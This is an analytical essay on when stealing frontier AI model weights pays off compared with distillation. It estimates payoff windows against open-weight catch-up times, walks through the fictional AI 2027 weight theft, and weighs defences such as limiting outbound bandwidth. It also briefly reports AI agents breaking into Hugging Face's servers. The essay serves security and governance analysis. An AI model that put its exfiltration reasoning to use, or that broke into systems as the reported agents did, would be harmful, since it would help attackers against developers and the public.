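The dates in the government's advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither can have helped to train the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, but that would not explain how DeepSeek had data from GPT-5 by mid-2025. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly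 which model was trained on which.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The advisory says only that distillation makes development times "significantly shorter". Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional committee that leading AI researchers consistently gave him two reasons for China's fast progress: distillation and access to American computing power. The summary of his remarks by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP doesn't say how much each contributed.

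Counting tokens doesn't settle the question either. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, an assumed figure, the total would be 26 billion, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of a training run on ten trillion tokens. Distilled answers could still have an effect far out of proportion to that share, because the last stages of training use much less data than the first and strongly affect how well a model follows instructions, reasons and uses tools.

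Open-weight models have gained most in coding, which fits the idea that distillation helps. Anthropic says all three campaigns in its February post targeted coding, tool use and long tasks. However, programs are easy to test automatically, so developers can also train models on coding without a teacher, which would also lead to fast progress.

Developers sometimes have little time to distill a rival's model before releasing their own. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 came out. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the final weeks of training, when it must already have built most of the model. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that K3 beat Fable 5 and other models at rebuilding software projects. If that is true, copying Fable's answers probably doesn't fully explain this skill.

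GLM-5.3 raises a similar doubt. The advisory says Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as well as data from a Claude Opus model. Yet on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored well above both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and close to Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's chosen partners could use. Z.ai reported GLM-5.3's score itself, and it may have copied from other models that the agencies don't know about. Still, Z.ai seems to have added a good deal of skill by other means.

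Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. If open-weight developers had then fallen further behind, that would have suggested distillation was essential, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. This doesn't show that Moonshot could have caught up without distillation, because it had reportedly switched to distilling OpenAI's model by then.

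Distillation seems to shorten the catch-up time, mainly for the skills it targets, but developers who use it still seem to do much of the work themselves. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. How many months it saves is unknown.

### A substitute for theft that shortens its payoff

Distillation is often a better deal than stealing weights for a company that can train its own models. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, so the assumed 26 billion tokens would cost $780,000. The company also needs a capable model to improve and the chips to train it, which an AI developer already has.

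A company using distillation can also switch to a newer model when one is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company with a stolen copy of the older Claude would have had to break in again to get the new one. But a stolen copy has all of the original model's abilities, including those that someone distilling the model wouldn't think to ask about.

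A criminal gang that can run a model but not train one doesn't benefit directly from distillation. But distillation helps developers publish better open-weight models, which reduce the gang's advantage. Suppose distillation cuts a model's catch-up time by a third, from nine months to six. If a thief copies the model two months after release and needs another month to set it up, the time left to benefit from it would fall by half, from six months to three.

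If defences against distillation work, open-weight models take longer to catch up, so a stolen copy keeps its advantage for longer. Developers that can no longer learn from a closed model's answers also have more reason to want its weights. With the weights, they could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, without the risk of having their accounts banned, and see the probabilities and hidden reasoning that the model's developer keeps from customers.

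Distillation also requires access to the model being copied. Rivals can collect answers from a model sold to the public, or from a restricted one if they get hold of a partner's account. They can't do this with an unreleased model that only the developer's staff can use, so in that case distillation is not an alternative to breaking in.

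## How long theft pays for different thieves

Most recent measurements of a closed model's catch-up time fall between four and ten months. The table gives the payoff window, in months, for four such values, using the formula W = C − a − d and allowing one month to set up the stolen copy. These windows apply to a thief whose best alternative is an open-weight model.

| Catch-up time, in months | A case of about this length | Theft two months before release | Theft at release | Theft three months after release |
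|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | The median closed record holder on the ECI | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | GPT-5 on the ECI | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | The upper estimate for private tests | 11 | 9 | 6 |

A thief who needs three months to set up the copy loses up to two more months in every case. A thief who could pay the developer for access gets one month from the early theft and nothing from the other two, whatever the catch-up time.

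None of these windows lasts a year. While open-weight models are this close behind, stolen weights alone probably won't let a rival "erase potentially years of technological advantage", as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns they could. To gain years, a thief would have to use the months of advantage to get something that lasts, which is much easier for some purposes than others.

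### Selling access or the file

Banerjee doubts that anyone could make money by offering a stolen model to the public. He argues that even a state such as Russia has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on sale, but he expects its developer to respond with a better product.

A long catch-up time barely helps this seller. The developer offers the same model from release day, usually at a lower price, so ordinary customers don't need to buy from the thief. The windows in the table matter only for customers the developer turns away.

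Selling the file looks more promising. Banerjee thinks a country in the race for advanced AI might pay more than $100 million for it, though he questions whether it is worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. If open models caught up in two months, a buyer who received the file on release day and took a month to set it up would get one month of advantage for the $100 million.

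The private tests suggest a lag of eight to ten months instead. Even if the thief spent two months finding a buyer, the buyer would still have five to seven months of advantage, at a cost of $14 million to $20 million a month plus chips. A government with a large AI programme might pay that, so Banerjee's doubt about resale depends heavily on his short estimate of the lag.

The thief would have to sell quickly, though. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers improve their models mainly by giving them more computing power while they run, instead of training them on a larger scale. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training an equivalent model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year, or by half every six months. A state willing to pay $100 million for this saving in January should offer no more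 than $50 million in July, even if nobody has published an equal model by then. The state would also have to pay to run the model, which for a large service would cost much more than training it.

Some buyers who can't get legal access to the best closed models can still use them in other ways. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI described Chinese companies getting around its restrictions through intermediaries, including networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A buyer who goes through an intermediary can switch to new models as they come out and needs no chips to run them.

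But the developer's computers still process every request, which is unacceptable to, say, a defence ministry that wants to analyse secret documents. The ministry's best alternative is an open-weight model on its own machines, so it would benefit from a stolen model for the whole payoff window and is probably the best customer a thief could find.

The thief cannot guarantee that a buyer will be the only one, because the thief can keep the file and sell more copies. If any holder publishes the file, all of them lose their advantage over the public at once. Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to publish it, since admitting to the theft of an American frontier model would hurt them diplomatically. He thinks an activist who believes in open software might publish it on principle.

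### Breaking into computers

Three months may be enough for a group that wants to break into computers. After that, the group still has the data it copied, and it may still have *footholds*, hidden ways back into the networks it entered.

Suppose a stolen model lets a gang gain ten more footholds a month in victims' networks than the best free model would, for three months, until a free model catches up. Suppose also that a foothold lasts a year on average, with the same chance of discovery every month. The 30 extra footholds give the gang a total of 360 months of access. Only about 41 of those months come before the free model catches up, so almost nine-tenths of the benefit comes afterward.

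Defenders can use the preparation time that AISI describes to prevent some of these break-ins. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open-weight ones. It argues that if closed models turned out to be safe and open-weight ones dangerous, the closed models could use that time to warn people and help them prepare.

Theft gives defenders less time to prepare. If a thief copies a model on release day and takes a month to set it up, defenders get at most a one-month head start. If the thief copies it two months before release and setup still takes a month, the thief can use it a month before defenders can, unless the developer has given selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

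Finding weaknesses is only part of the work, since somebody also has to check which ones are real. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines how quickly defenders can fix software flaws, argues for comparing models by the total cost of reaching a given quality. A cheap model that reports many false alarms may cost more overall, but a small model can save money as a first filter for a stronger one. A thief can do the same, giving the routine work to a free model and keeping the expensive stolen one for the hard parts. This would help a gang with few chips do more in the short time before the stolen model loses its value.

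Defenders also need permission to use the model's full abilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models it had already tried.

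A thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's filters, so defenders get the full benefit of their head start only if the developer approves them before an attack. A company that discovers intruders in its network can't wait weeks for verification.

### Speeding up AI research

A thief who uses a stolen model for AI research may gain more after the window closes than during it, because the stolen model helps build a better one, which then helps build the next.

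*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, offers a way to estimate the gain. It describes how much an AI model speeds up research with a multiplier, m. If m is 3, researchers improve their algorithms as much in one month as they would otherwise have done in three. The scenario assumes that better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and more computing power for the other half. If only the first half speeds up, the overall rate of progress is (m + 1) / 2 times normal, and using the model for W months yields this many extra months of progress:

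W × (m − 1) / 2

A thief who used a model with an m of 3 for six months would gain six months of extra progress. Suppose a free model with the same m then appeared, but the thief had already built a private model with an m of 5. The thief would progress at three times the normal rate, and users of the free model at twice the normal rate. Over the next six months, the thief would gain another six months on those users, even though the stolen model no longer gave the thief an advantage.

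These gains require a lot of computing power. In June 2027 of the scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model and another 25 per cent for experiments. A thief with enough chips to run many copies of a stolen model might still be unable to test most of the copies' ideas.

A shortage of chips can also make each copy less capable. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in the computing power a model uses while working improves it about as much as a fivefold increase in the computing power used to train it. By this rule, if a thief can give each task only a hundredth of the computing power that the developer would, the stolen model would perform like one trained with about 25 times less. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, because extra computing power helps far more with some tasks than with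 others. But the rule suggests that a thief with too few chips may never get the performance that made the model worth stealing.

The thief most likely to profit is another AI developer, or a state that can give its researchers tens of thousands of chips. A criminal gang could steal the same model and get almost no research out of it.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, Chinese leaders conclude in 2026 that they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. They must choose between taking Agent-1, the company's current model, and waiting for something better. Agent-1 would speed up their algorithmic research by nearly 50 per cent, whereas its successor, Agent-2, triples OpenBrain's pace.

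By the formula above, a month with Agent-1 yields a quarter of a month of extra progress, and a month with Agent-2 yields a full month. If China has only one chance to steal a model, waiting for Agent-2 quadruples the monthly gain, but OpenBrain might improve its security in the meantime.

China waits until February 2027, when its agents use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 in pieces from 25 servers. The file is about 2.5 terabytes, and the operation takes less than two hours. Russia also tries, but it fails because it has waited too long and hasn't infiltrated the right places.

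By August, China's leading AI company, DeepCent, has Agent-2 running and has trained it further. But DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. China has about 10 per cent of the world's total, while OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent.

China was about six months behind before the theft and is two months behind in August. But OpenBrain's algorithmic progress was already 10 times the old pace in June and has reached 25 times, so two months of its work now amount to between 20 and 50 months at the old pace. If AI research accelerated like this, *AI Security Priorities* would be right to speak of years of advantage, and a lag in calendar months would be a poor measure of what a thief had gained.

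Even in this story, Agent-2 itself becomes outdated quickly. By July, five months after the theft, other American companies are releasing models nearly as capable as what OpenBrain had in January. China's lasting benefit comes from the research it did with Agent-2 in those months.

Sceptics doubt that the Chinese state is racing towards human-level general AI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found no substantive proof of such a race. It also cites a debate at the publication ChinaTalk that favoured the sceptics, on the grounds that private companies drove most AI development and officials cared more about practical uses. ChinaTalk cautioned that this described only early 2025.

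The speed of AI progress is also uncertain. One reader of *AI 2027* objected that its forecasters had drawn a curve steeper than exponential, and that an exponential curve would put the events years later. The forecasters replied that they had reached their view before seeing the data in that chart, and that new data points already lay above the exponential curve. They also say events in 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in their scenario. If progress accelerates more slowly, the months gained from a stolen model would give the thief a much smaller advantage.

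The assumption that there is only one theft is also debatable. A state that already had people inside the company might manage a second, but OpenBrain would be on guard, and another stolen model would save little time for a thief only two months behind.

### What the design teaches

What a research group learns from a stolen design keeps its value until rivals discover or publish the same ideas.

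Banerjee expects researchers to learn little from a stolen model beyond its architecture, unless the model absorbed trade secrets in training. A reader of his post doubted that current models contain such secrets, but thought researchers might learn something useful from the architecture alone and might even find clues about the training data in the weights.

A thief who learns a trick that cuts the computing power needed for training by a third is about 4.7 months ahead of where they would otherwise be (8 × log₂ 1.5). This assumes that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance still halves every eight months, the rate in RAND's study of algorithmic secrets. The trick keeps helping as long as the thief's later models use a similar design.

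General ideas, such as how to divide a model into parts so that it costs less to run, probably stay useful longest. They can remain useful through several releases, since a developer is unlikely to redesign everything each time. Details that suit one generation of chips, or work around a flaw in one model, become useless sooner.

A thief can't learn much from the weights about how the developer chose the training data or which expensive experiments failed. RAND points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company cannot lock it away on a few secure servers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares stealing a kilobyte of important secrets a month with stealing a 2-terabyte file. A spy could memorise the kilobyte. A thief who mainly wants to learn how to build better models therefore has reason to bribe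 an engineer before trying to steal the weights, and a developer has to protect its methods for longer than any one model.

### Whether fast catch-up discourages theft

Stealing a model seems less worthwhile if a free one will soon be just as good. Similarly, Dean expected leading American companies to give security less priority in 2025, because DeepSeek had brought open-weight models closer to theirs and because it was useful to let many employees work with the weights. He expected this to change once models could substantially speed up AI research, since a lead in research speed can compound.

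The table supports the claim for models already on sale. If the catch-up time is four months, a thief who steals a model three months after release gets nothing. But fast catch-up also makes early theft relatively more attractive. Stealing a model two months before release, rather than at release, lengthens the window by about a fifth (from nine months to eleven) if the catch-up time is ten months, and by two-thirds (from three months to five) if it is four.

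The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased internal models is the real danger to American interests. The arithmetic supports this, particularly when open-weight models are close behind. A developer should therefore have its strongest protection in place by the first day of internal use rather than at public launch.

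That protection can end when an open-weight model matches the closed one at the tasks a thief would want it for. A developer that uses a model internally for two months would then guard the weights for six months in total if open-weight models take four more months to catch up, or for a year if they take ten. General benchmarks are not enough to decide the date, because a model may have an open-weight equal in programming while still being ahead in long cyberattacks, and there are no good measurements for biology. A model that the developer never releases needs protection until somebody else offers one as good.

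*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, argues that better security could give countries more reason to race to build very powerful AI, because the winner's lead would last longer if losers couldn't easily steal its weights. The post presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that better security would do more harm than good. The effect should be smaller while open-weight models catch up quickly, because they shorten the winner's lead even without theft.

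### Thieves who are already close

When an AI developer's best alternative to a stolen model is a model of its own, the catch-up time in the formula is the time until one of its own models or an open-weight model matches the stolen one, whichever comes first.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If open-weight models took at least as long to catch up, a Chinese developer with the average lag would have gained six months by stealing a model on release day and setting it up in one month. A developer only two months behind would have gained one month. A thief far behind benefits only until open-weight models match the stolen one.

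The thief closest to the frontier gets the shortest window but may still gain the most. A rival developer that runs 100,000 copies for one month gets 100,000 months of work, while a gang that runs 100 copies for five months gets 500. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American AI companies, but the secrets aren't very useful to Russia because it has no major AI project of its own.

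A developer with strong competitors therefore has the most to lose from theft by those competitors in the weeks just before and after a model's release. Once a rival has built an equally capable model, it can still learn something about design from the old weights, but it gains no extra capability. Criminals and governments without AI companies may still want those weights, so the developer can't stop protecting them entirely, but it can concentrate its most expensive defences on its newest models.

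### Stealing again

The faster open-weight models catch up with a stolen model, the more often a thief who needs to stay ahead of them must steal a new one. A thief who steals each model at release and takes a month to set it up needs a new one every three months to stay ahead without interruption if open-weight models catch up in four months, and every nine months if they catch up in ten.

A thief can keep stealing only as long as their way in survives each theft. If the chance of that is q every time, a thief who continues until it fails can expect 1 / (1 − q) successful thefts, including the first. That is two thefts if q is 0.5 and ten if q is 0.9. If each theft gives three months of advantage and these periods do not overlap, the thief can expect a total of six months of advantage with two thefts and two and a half years with ten.

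When rivals catch up quickly, lasting access to the developer's network is worth much more than any single stolen model. Detecting a theft also becomes more valuable. A developer that discovers the intrusion and cuts off access may be too late to save that model, but the thief then benefits only until that model loses its value. A thief may have to choose between copying a model quickly and leaving no trace. Waiting uses up months in which the model is still valuable, while being discovered may mean losing access to every future model.

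Well-funded attackers plan over longer periods than these windows. Dean uses RAND's five levels of attacker, in which a typical operation by a leading intelligence agency lasts about a year and costs up to $10 million. The most ambitious operations last several years, involve about a thousand specialists and cost up to $1 billion. An attacker who prepares for a year can't know which model will be on the servers by then, so they aim to get into the company and take the best model there at the time.

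The defences against them also take a long time to build. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI companies at level 2 or 3 of the corresponding five levels of security, and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. Dean thinks a top-priority government effort in 2027 could get from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months, but he assumes help from AI with superhuman cyber skills. Even at that pace, a company that started when a dangerous model appeared would finish after the table's longest window had closed, so it has to start building the defences before the model exists. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

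A developer can also shorten the window by slowing the theft. Dean says the main difficulty in reaching level 3 is restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres. If a thief could send out only about 320 kilobytes a second, copying a 2.5-terabyte file like Agent-2 would take three months instead of two hours. A thief who started on release day would then do no better than one who copied the whole model at once three months later. The thief would gain nothing if the catch-up time were four months, but would still have a six-month advantage if it were ten. In the ten-month case, the developer would need a much tighter limit or a good chance of noticing the transfer before it finished.
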